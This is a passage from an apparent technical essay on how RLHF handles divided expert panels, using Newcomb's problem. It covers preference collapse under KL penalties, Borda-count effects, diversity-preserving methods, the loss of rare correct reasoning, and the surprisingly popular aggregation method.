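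To correct a shared error, the developer has to know its direction, which is sometimes possible even on contested questions. Someone could write the arguments for one box and two boxes in both a confident and a hedged style, and the experts could compare all four versions. If confidence adds the same amount to each argument's score, the developer can subtract that amount from the original gap of 0.85 between A and B. The same method works for length. But this method can't show whether the seven experts favour A because they all rely on a mistaken principle, since nobody can write two versions of the argument that differ only in whether the principle is true.

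Lang and colleagues find a similar limit when they consider a developer who can model exactly what evaluators believe when they see a particular log. The evaluators' comparisons then determine the true values in some cases, but in others they leave so much ambiguity that the trained system could still be arbitrarily bad. In practice, the developer would also have to find out what the evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that people's choices can't reveal both their values and how they make mistakes without further assumptions. The seven-to-three vote is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect either good judgement or a shared error.

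Annotators' beliefs about the model can also change their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but much worse for a poor one, so the right ranking depends on how well the car will drive after training. In their human study, changing participants' beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences.

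They also prove a bound for a simple case, in which an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ and the trained system follows every preference exactly. The system's expected return then falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement. This suggests telling annotators what the model can and can't do, which is an easy precaution. A clinician might reasonably prefer a reply that explores a patient's worries if the model can handle what comes next, and one that refers the patient to a professional if it can't.

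### When the correction is wrong

Unlike a ranking, a correction shows the model which sentence was wrong and what to put in its place. But an expert will miss some mistakes, and their effect depends on how the developer uses the edit. Suppose an answer contains four mistakes and the expert fixes two. If the developer trains the model to prefer the edited version to the original, the other two mistakes appear in both, so the comparison teaches the model nothing about them. If the developer uses the edited version as a demonstration, the model learns to reproduce the two remaining mistakes. Developers who use edits as demonstrations should therefore have someone else read the complete text first.

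Expert corrections can also introduce errors. Peer review gives some idea of how often, because reviewers are experts who criticise long and difficult texts. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students in AI spent a total of 244 hours assessing 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. They judged 15.2% of the criticisms to be misinformed, meaning incorrect or based on a false premise about the paper, and 26.4% of the questions to be misinformed, meaning the paper already answered them.

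Those two figures measure different failures. Asking a question that the paper already answers is careless, but an author can point to the page. A misinformed criticism is more dangerous as training data, because a model that learns from it may replace a true statement with a false one. The 15.2% also leaves out many errors, since a reviewer can describe a paper accurately and still misjudge its method. However, reviewers often work in a hurry, and an expert paid to correct a one-page answer might do better.

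The students were not a perfect standard either, because their verdicts diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or depended on a false premise that the reviewer hadn't stated. Ryu and colleagues therefore had an AI system break each argument into its premises, including the unstated ones, and asked the students to judge them separately. When eight AI models made the same judgements, they agreed with the students only moderately, but noticeably more on premises than on whole criticisms. Newer models may do better.

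As with demonstrations, a second expert helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misjudges 15.2% of points, both will be wrong on about 2.3%.

Suppose answer B says that your choice is evidence about what the predictor did. A two-boxer might delete this sentence, thinking it confuses evidence with cause. That correction is wrong because the sentence doesn't mention causes, and a careful two-boxer would agree once someone pointed this out. The same expert might also replace "so you should take only the closed box" with the opposite advice. A second reader can't settle whether that edit is an improvement, and another two-boxer will probably approve it.

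Developers should therefore ask experts to give a reason for each edit and to mark whether it concerns the statement of the problem, a step in the reasoning or the conclusion. An expert from the rival school can then review the edits to the problem statement and the reasoning, and the developer can train on the ones both experts accept. Where the experts disagree about the conclusion, the developer should keep both versions and label them by school, as with demonstrations.

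## What training does with a divided panel

A developer can recruit experts from rival schools, record every vote correctly and still end up with a model that almost always gives one school's answer. A reward model can exactly match our ten experts' seven-to-three vote for answer A (take both boxes) over answer B (take only the closed one). But if the developer then optimises a language model against the reward model's scores as far as the usual settings allow, the language model will choose A over B more than 999 times in a thousand.

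### How seven votes in ten become near-certainty

If a share p of the annotators prefers A, the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores that fits their votes is

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

For seven votes in ten, this is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

Now let q be the probability that the trained model gives A when it gives one of the two answers, and q₀ the same probability in the reference model. Optimisation looks for the q that maximises

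expected score − β × [q log(q / q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is zero when q equals q₀. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

A small increase in q raises the expected score in proportion to the gap, and it raises the penalty in proportion to how far the odds have already moved. At the best q, the two effects balance:

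gap = β × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(q₀ / (1 − q₀))]

Substituting the first formula for the gap and rearranging gives

odds of A over B after training = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result and show that it also covers direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds among annotators to a power between 10 and 100.

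Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A over B are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so it gives A 99.98% of the time. With β at 1, the exponent is 1 and the model gives A 70% of the time, matching the panel's vote.

| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
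| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

When β is 0.1, the penalty has little effect because it is much smaller than the possible gain in expected score. Moving from 50% to nearly 100% raises the expected score by about 0.42. The divergence from equal odds can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is at most 0.07. When β is 1, the penalty could reach 0.69, and the expected score minus the penalty is highest at 70%.

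A developer can't set β to 1 for everything, because a high β also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which people like less (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, *Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025). Suppose the reference model gives a clear reply once in a hundred attempts and a muddled one the rest of the time, and 95% of annotators prefer the clear one. The trained model would give the clear reply only 16% of the time with β at 1, but almost always with β at 0.1.

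The formula describes the best possible result of optimisation, but developers often stop training before reaching it. The formula also assumes that the reward model estimates the gap correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that a low β could correct for a badly scaled reward model. If the fitted gap were 0.085 instead of 0.85, a β of 0.1 would bring the model back to 70%. A developer can check the scaling by comparing the reward model's predicted percentages with new votes from similar annotators.

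### Preference collapse and the reference model

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when training virtually disregards minority preferences. Earlier researchers often blamed the reward model, arguing either that one set of scores is too crude for a varied population or that the reward model overfits a small dataset. Xiao and colleagues show that collapse can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

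Their main argument is that even when β is 1, training carries over whatever leaning the reference model already had, because it multiplies the odds among annotators by the reference odds. If annotators prefer A by seven to three and the reference model gives A 99% of the time, the trained model gives it 99.6% of the time. If the reference model gives A 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 2.3% of the time. A correct answer that is rare from the start can therefore stay rare even when most annotators prefer it.

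Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove this bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but training still optimizes toward the wrong target.

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two models that are small and old by today's standards, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated how likely the reference model was to give one rather than the other. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. The team suspects that differences in answer length explain the extreme probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each word has a one-in-two chance, ten extra words make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

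If they are right about length, the experiment is weak evidence about opinions. A model might be a thousand times less likely to write a particular long argument for one-boxing than a particular short argument for two-boxing, and still argue for one-boxing half the time, because the long argument can be worded in so many ways. To apply the formula to conclusions, we have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that reach each conclusion and assume that texts with the same conclusion get similar scores.

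There is more direct evidence that models neglect minority opinions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often put more than 99% of the probability on a population's dominant opinion. But that result doesn't isolate β or the reference model as the cause.

### When there are three answers

With three or more answers, the reward model itself can depart from the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, consider annotators who differ in ways that affect their choices but aren't recorded in the training data, such as their school of thought. They prove that standard training then combines the annotators' judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every rival they rank below it, and the answer with the most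 points wins.

Suppose our panel also considers answer C, which defends the third view of Newcomb's problem, the one about the predictor's model of you. The experts rank the three answers as follows:

| Number of experts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | C | B |
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A |

In a head-to-head vote, A would beat B by seven to three and C by six to four. But C gets 14 points, A gets 13 and B gets 3, because all ten experts rank C above B.

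If the developer collects every comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put C about 0.16 above A. With β at 0.1 and equal reference odds, the trained model gives C about 83% of the time, A about 17%, and B almost never. Without the comparisons involving B, which is nobody's first choice, the six-to-four vote for A over C would have led the model to give A 98% of the time.

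*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five annotators, in which three rank the same answer first but another gets a higher fitted score.

C isn't obviously a bad choice, since no expert ranks it last and three rank A last. But a developer who fits a reward model has adopted a particular voting rule, probably without meaning to, and the outcome depends on which answers the annotators happened to compare.

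Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that some annotators love and others reject would have a wide spread, whereas a single score would make it look mediocre. In their chatbot experiments, the method detected hidden differences in the data and made the models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Developers can use a wide spread as a sign that a question may be contested, but they still have to decide what the model should answer.

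### Changing the penalty

One way to preserve a split in the panel is to change what the KL penalty rewards. The penalty encourages the model to spread its probability over many answers and discourages answers to which the reference model assigns low probability.

Xiao and colleagues proposed keeping only the part that encourages variety, with a weight of exactly 1. They call this preference matching, and prove that the optimal model gives each answer with probability proportional to e raised to that answer's score. For our panel, that model would give A 70% of the time and B 30%, whatever the reference model preferred.

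In practice, this method damaged the models' writing. The OPT model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step) was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. One of the Llama model's replies was just the word "thank" repeated. This probably happened because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the new penalty doesn't rule them out. Even if the reward model gives each one a low score, there are so many that together they can take most of the probability.

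Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the usual penalty for texts to which the reference model assigns very low probability and used the matching version for the rest. They measured the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The mismatch fell by about 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by about 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

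These figures are less relevant to our panel than they look. The Llama result uses a β of 1 and the OPT result a β of 0.1, and the researchers divided the scores by β before comparing them. At a β of 0.1, the target for our panel would therefore be to give A 99.98% of the time, so a model that always gave A would score almost perfectly. The remaining mismatches, which average 0.68 and 1.57, are also surprisingly large. A model that should give A 70% of the time but gives it 99.98% of the time would have a mismatch of only about 0.35, so those averages must include many pairs on which the model and the reward model differ much more, perhaps because one answer was longer. The repaired method also roughly doubled the average length of the models' answers and slightly raised their perplexity.

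Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the penalty but give each its own strength. They use α (alpha) for the part that encourages variety and β for the part that keeps the model close to the reference model. The odds for two answers become

odds of A over B = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, our panel's model gives A 70% of the time if the reference odds are equal, 79% if they are 99 to 1 for A, and 60% if they are 99 to 1 for B. This setting preserves most of the split and greatly weakens the reference model's influence.

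Changing the odds between whole answers works better than raising the temperature, which changes the odds for every word. If a model could answer only A or B, each a single word, sampling at a temperature of 10 would undo a β of 0.1 and restore the 70:30 split. But in a long answer, a high temperature makes a nonsensical word more likely at every step. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a model's story about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code at a temperature of just 1.4.

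They tested their method on versions of Mistral-7B, pairing each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. The method gave a better trade-off than standard training with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and beat several more refined ways of sampling in six. Given 128 attempts at hard school maths problems, the model solved 10% more with this method than with standard training. However, standard training did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt. Quality also fell as α rose, and the best results came from values between standard training and full proportionality. A developer who wants to preserve a 70:30 split exactly should therefore expect worse answers.

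Lanchantin and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged but change which pairs of answers the model learns from. For each prompt, they generate many answers, score them, and train the model to prefer the rarest of the high-scoring answers to the most common of the low-scoring ones. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person, it produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Their method made the model's invented names, cities and jobs up to 45.6% more varied than a standard method did, with no loss of quality.

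These were creative tasks, in which no invented name is wrong. On a contested question, the result would depend on the threshold for a high score. If B scores just below it, the method does nothing to preserve B. If both A and B reach it, the method is designed to make them about equally likely, which doesn't match a seven-to-three vote either.

### Changing how the votes count

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate reward model for each group of annotators. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance. A program assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The program then trains the language model, repeatedly finding the group whose reward model scores its answers lowest and adjusting the language model to raise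 that score.

In the first test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

In a larger test on a model called Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The model trained with the new method beat the original Tulu2-7B 60% of the time, judged by the second group's preferences. The model trained the standard way won 52% of the time with equal groups and 45% when the first group was ten times larger. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts and simulated annotators, so small differences mean little.

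Unlike a film review, which can be both positive and short, an answer to Newcomb's problem can't recommend both one box and two. Suppose each camp scores its own answer at 1 and the other's at 0. To maximize the worse-off camp's average score, the model must give each answer half the time. This holds even if the vote is 99 to 1, so a lone dissenter gets as much weight as everyone else combined. The method looks more attractive if both camps can accept the same answer. If each camp gives 0.6 to a fair explanation of both arguments, that answer beats an even mixture, which gives each camp an average of 0.5.

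The developer also has to decide which group is worse off. Only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter, so a lower score from one group's reward model than from another's doesn't by itself show that the first group is less satisfied. The developer needs a common baseline, such as how each group rates the reference model's answers.

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning, which replaces scores with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Two language models compete to produce the preferred answer, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing how it answers.

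A divided panel can have preferences that no set of scores can fit. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If two models instead compete to give the answer that more annotators prefer, the Nash equilibrium is for each model to give each answer a third of the time.

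But Nash learning doesn't preserve an ordinary split between two answers. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the model gives a mixture of answers only if no single answer would win a majority against every other. Our panel's model would therefore always give A, both when the only answers are A and B and with the three answers in the earlier table. A standard reward model scores C highest of those three.

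Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about open-ended prompts, which have a vast number of possible answers. They prove that if annotators draw their rankings at random from a broad class of distributions, the chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero as the number of answers grows. The model would then usually give a mixture of answers.

But members of a school of thought don't rank answers this way. If seven experts rank every two-boxing answer above every one-boxing answer, another of Liu and colleagues' theorems implies that at equilibrium the model will give only two-boxing answers, though their wording will vary. Slocum and colleagues observe that training two competing models is also complicated.

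### The case for a single answer

Methods that preserve disagreement also preserve mistakes. Suppose seven out of ten pharmacists choose the correct dose of a drug and three misread the question. A model that matched their votes would give the wrong dose three times in ten. Standard training with β at 0.1 would almost eliminate this error.

Researchers who want to preserve minority preferences accept that favouring the majority is sometimes right. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match annotators' votes only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. When disagreement is noise, favouring the majority removes errors, much as low temperature did for the chess models trained on weak players' games.

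Giving a single answer also keeps a model consistent. If a model instead gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, a user who asks it the same question about Newcomb's problem twice has a 42% chance of getting opposite advice.

Sampling answers in proportion to the panel's opinions does not make a model more accurate than always giving the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose the panel splits 70:30 between A and B, one of which is correct, and A has an 84% chance of being correct. A model that always gives A is right with 84% probability, while one that reproduces the split is right with only 64% probability. If A's chance is only 16%, reproducing the split does better than always giving A (36% against 16%), but always giving B would do better still. Sampling does prevent every user from getting the same wrong answer.

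Varied answers are more useful when someone can test them. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which annotators favour one technique by 60% to 40%, but only the less popular technique works. A model that always tries the popular technique will keep failing, while a more varied one will eventually find a solution that a checker can confirm. A user who asks for ten answers to Newcomb's problem will get about seven arguments for taking two boxes and three for taking one. Like the developer with a divided panel, they have no checker to show which side is right.

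A better model would give the same answer each time and include the disagreement in it. It could explain both arguments and add that seven of the ten experts consulted favoured taking both boxes. Users would get consistent information, and the minority's argument would reach all of them instead of three in ten. But standard training will produce this answer only if the answer scores well against confident arguments for one side, so annotators need clear instructions to reward it.

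The 70:30 split is a fact about opinion. The proportions are worth keeping if the developer wants to know what decision theorists think and the ten experts are representative. Coyne would count this as using annotators as evidence about a community. But even a model that reproduces the proportions perfectly provides no evidence about which choice is rational beyond the original votes.

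## When the correct reasoning is rare

Suppose the three experts who prefer B are right that taking only the closed box is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose also that the reference model argues for taking one box in only 10% of its answers, so the odds start at 9 to 1 for A. With β at 0.1, optimising for a seven-to-three vote multiplies those odds by about 4,800, so the trained model gives B about once in 43,000 answers.

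This affects later feedback because annotators in each new round usually compare answers from the latest model. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers per prompt. The chance that at least one of nine answers defends B is 61% if they come from the reference model, but about 1 in 4,800 if they come from the trained model. Even if all ten experts came to favour B, they would spend the next round choosing between arguments for two boxes. Annotators can't raise the score of reasoning that the model never produces.

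The model may still be able to produce the argument. A user who asks for the case for taking one box will probably get it, and the developer can go back to the reference model or have an expert write the argument out. But people will only take these steps if they suspect that the argument is missing.

### What optimisation does to rare correct answers

Researchers mostly study this loss on maths and programming problems, where a program can check the answers and supply the reward.

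Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified version of this training. The developer samples N attempts at a problem and rewards the correct ones. If the model uses a particular correct line of reasoning with probability π, the chance that it turns up and earns a reward is

1 − (1 − π)^N

If a model makes eight attempts, a line of reasoning that it uses 20% of the time has an 83% chance of appearing at least once. An equally correct one that it uses 1% of the time has an 8% chance. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias.

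A rare line of reasoning that goes unrewarded also becomes less likely as the rewarded lines become more likely. Suppose the 20% line earns a reward of 1, the 1% line doesn't appear, and β is 0.1. By the formula in their proof, the first line's probability rises to nearly 100% and the second's falls to about 1 in 440,000.

They also describe a "reinforcement bias". If every correct line of reasoning earns the reward, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had, so the 20% line gains twenty times as much as the 1% line. Both lines become more common and the ratio between them stays the same, so the bias is less harmful than it sounds. The serious losses are among lines that no one sampled.

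The experiments measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In one comparison, a standard training method raised the score by 9.49 points with a single attempt. With 2,048 attempts the improvement shrank to 0.71 points, and with 8,192 the trained model scored 3.80 points below the model it started from.

Gai and colleagues then changed the reward so that rarer correct answers get a larger bonus and rarer wrong answers get a larger penalty. The resulting model beat the starting model at every number of attempts they tried, by 12.73 points with one attempt and 1.60 points with 8,192. So training can preserve rare correct answers if the developer knows which answers are correct.

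Without that knowledge, the developer can only encourage variety in all answers equally. Gai and colleagues also tested this approach, which raised the score by 3.4% on a number puzzle with nearly 16 correct solutions per problem but lowered it by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with 1.5 per problem. A contested question with a single right conclusion is probably closer to the logic puzzle.

### The dispute over many attempts

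A model can improve its average score while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 3%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 16.5% to 45%. But with a hundred attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 95% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

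Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with checkable rewards on maths, programming and visual reasoning. Across these areas, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

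A model with hundreds of attempts can hit on the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the original model answered 25 of the hardest ones correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced sound reasoning at least once. The results were similar for programming, where answers are hard to guess because a program has to pass every test.

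More surprisingly, a model trained with a small KL penalty, which should keep it close to its starting point, did much worse with 128 attempts than one trained without the penalty. The two did about equally well with a single attempt.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. They left open whether much more training would change the result, so their finding doesn't establish a limit for today's leading models. They also found that learning to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

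*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this conclusion. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, so redistribution doesn't explain all of the improvement.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets stuck, because a problem with no correct attempt gives the model nothing to learn from, but argues that the right sequence of training problems can overcome this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the original model rarely solves, as the selection-bias formula would predict. In a study of 3,000 prompts, keeping the model close to its original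 behaviour on those problems preserved the rare correct answers. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether better methods can avoid the narrowing, and the evidence so far suggests they can.

All of these studies use checkable rewards, so they show what the optimiser does but only suggest what happens under human rankings. There is reason to expect worse results under human rankings, because a checker rewards a rare correct answer whenever it turns up, while our panel would vote B down seven to three even if it saw B every time. However, a reward model also scores answers that no annotator has seen, so a rare argument might benefit from resembling ones that annotators liked. None of these experiments measures which effect is larger.

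Still, a developer could borrow the idea of optimizing less strongly on some prompts. If β were 1 on questions that divide the experts and 0.1 elsewhere, our model would give B in about 4.5% of its answers to Newcomb's problem instead of once in 43,000. That is less than the 10% it started with, because most of the panel prefers A, but annotators in later rounds would sometimes see B.

### Voting over a model's own answers

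The right answer can also be discarded after training, when someone asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. As with a panel of experts, this works well when the wrong answers are scattered but fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%, a majority vote over 11 attempts is right only 8% of the time.

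*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of cases in which something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. A single model's answers have much in common because they come from the same training.

For example, suppose each of a model's answers has an 80% chance of being right on nine questions in ten, and a 30% chance on the tenth. A single answer is right 75% of the time on average. A majority vote over many answers is right 90% of the time, but it discards every correct answer to the tenth question. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over majority voting because a vote can hide that a model found the right answer.

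On a contested question, nobody can pick the right answer out of a hundred. For Newcomb's problem, taking a vote among the answers instead would only confirm that the trained model nearly always gives A.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that can select a well-informed minority's answer over the majority's. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

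Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate it with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Reno is to the west, but most people get this wrong because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose 30% of people answer correctly and expect 15% of others to agree. The other 70% expect 90% to agree with them, which leaves 10% for the right answer. The average prediction for "west" is

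0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and wins.

Prelec and colleagues explain the method by comparing two possible worlds, the real one, where the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, and one where it is Philadelphia. Suppose 60% of people in the real world would say that Philadelphia is the capital, and 90% would say so in the other world. People who know these percentages but not which world they are in will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual figure of 60% is lower than they predict, which suggests that Philadelphia is not the capital.

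Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The artworks are the case most like our panel, because the majority of experts was often wrong. Few works are expensive, so professionals tended to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

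Results on future events are weaker. Rutchick and colleagues found that the method beat the majority only narrowly, and only among knowledgeable people. Among participants who scored well on a football quiz, it predicted 130 of 216 games correctly, while the majority got 127.5 (a tie counts as half). Among all participants, it did worse than the majority, with 111 correct against 116.5. It also did worse among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, getting 79 of 110 election races right while the majority got 85.

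We can apply the method to our ten experts. Suppose the seven two-boxers expect 85% of the panel to choose two boxes and the three one-boxers expect 75%. The average prediction is 82% but the actual share is 70%, so the method picks B. If everyone had predicted an even split, it would have picked A.

Prelec and colleagues say their method can handle claims nobody can verify, such as conjectures about history or law. But every item in their tests had a known answer, and Newcomb's problem may violate several of the method's assumptions.

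As *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains, the method relies on people knowing roughly how others would vote if a different answer were true. We can imagine this for Philadelphia, because if it were the capital, more people would have learned that it was. It is much harder to say how decision theorists' votes would depend on whether one-boxing were rational, because the published arguments might be exactly the same either way.

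The theory also treats each person's evidence as a separate clue. People who know about Harrisburg have a fact that the others lack, but our ten experts have mostly read the same papers and weigh them differently. The method would be more useful if the three one-boxers had noticed a flaw in a well-known argument that the other seven had missed.

Experts may also know too much about each other's opinions. Suppose a published survey had found that 60% of decision theorists would take both boxes, and all ten experts predicted 60%. The method would pick A because the developer happened to invite seven two-boxers. Experts could also cheat by predicting little support for their own side, to make its vote look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers.

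The predictions are still worth collecting, because they take little time and show whether the majority knows that the minority exists. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec describes the idea as giving "some extra attention" to people who expect to be in the minority. A developer can give them that attention by having someone read their arguments, without using the method to choose the answer.

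### When most experts were wrong

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. He was right about the drift, but most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because they correctly saw that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

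Measurements of the ocean floor in the 1960s settled the question of whether continents move. Stripes of magnetised rock form matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as we would expect if new rock forms at a ridge and spreads outwards. Suppose a developer had trained a model on geologists' votes in 1930, and nine in ten had preferred the answer that continents stay put. With β set to 0.1, the trained model would have been about 3.5 billion times more likely to give that answer than the correct one, even if the two had been equally likely before training.

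A more recent case took about a decade to resolve. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two researchers in Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterium was a major cause. Marshall drank a culture of it and his stomach became inflamed, but one person's illness wasn't enough evidence. Clinical trials settled the question by showing that ulcers often returned when patients stopped taking drugs that reduced acid, but rarely returned once antibiotics had cleared the infection.

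In both cases, the minority's view survived long enough for someone to make the decisive observation. We may never have such an observation for Newcomb's problem. A better argument might persuade most of the seven experts, but we would still have no independent way to check whether the new majority was right.

### Most dissent is wrong

We remember these stories because the dissenters won, and we hear much less about dissenters who were wrong. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists doubted it, other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the result, and the majority's view held up.

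Rare answers from a language model deserve even less trust than the views of dissenting experts. Many are slips, muddled reasoning or invented facts, and no one has spent years defending them. An optimiser that removes rare answers mostly removes bad ones, which is a large part of why trained models are useful.

Suppose a developer has twenty contested questions, each with a seven-to-three split. The minority is right on one of them, but the developer doesn't know which.

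| What the model does | Average number of correct conclusions in 20 | How often users see the correct dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's answer | 19 | Never |
| Gives each answer as often as the panel chose it | 13.6 | In 30% of answers to that question |
| Gives the majority's answer and explains the minority's argument | 19 | Every time |

The second policy gives up more than five correct conclusions to show the correct dissent less than a third of the time. The third looks much better, but it also shows users 19 mistaken arguments. Some users will waste time on them, and a few will believe them.

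If r is the share of dissents that are correct, keeping them all is worthwhile when

cost of losing a correct dissent > ((1 − r) / r) × cost of keeping a wrong one

If one dissent in twenty is correct, keeping them all is better than discarding them all only when losing a correct dissent does more than 19 times as much harm as keeping a wrong one. The threshold rises to 99 times if only one in a hundred is correct.

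If the minority is wrong about Newcomb's problem, the reader has only read an extra paragraph, so it makes sense to keep the minority's argument. In medicine, either leaving out a dissenting view or including one can do serious harm. Ignoring the bacterium left many patients with recurring ulcers, but a model that presented every fringe theory beside the standard treatment could lead people to abandon drugs that work. A developer might therefore have the model show such theories to researchers who ask for them and leave them out of ordinary advice.

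Nobody knows r for contested questions, because finding out would require settling them. Its value probably depends on how many experts hold the dissenting view. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% were barely better than chance. The simulated voters followed the method's assumptions, but the pattern suggests that a view held by three experts in ten deserves more effort to preserve than one held by one in a hundred.

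Storing an argument is far easier than including it in every answer. Even a developer who wants the model to give only the majority's view can save the reference model, the minority's demonstrations and the individual votes.

### Testing for lost arguments

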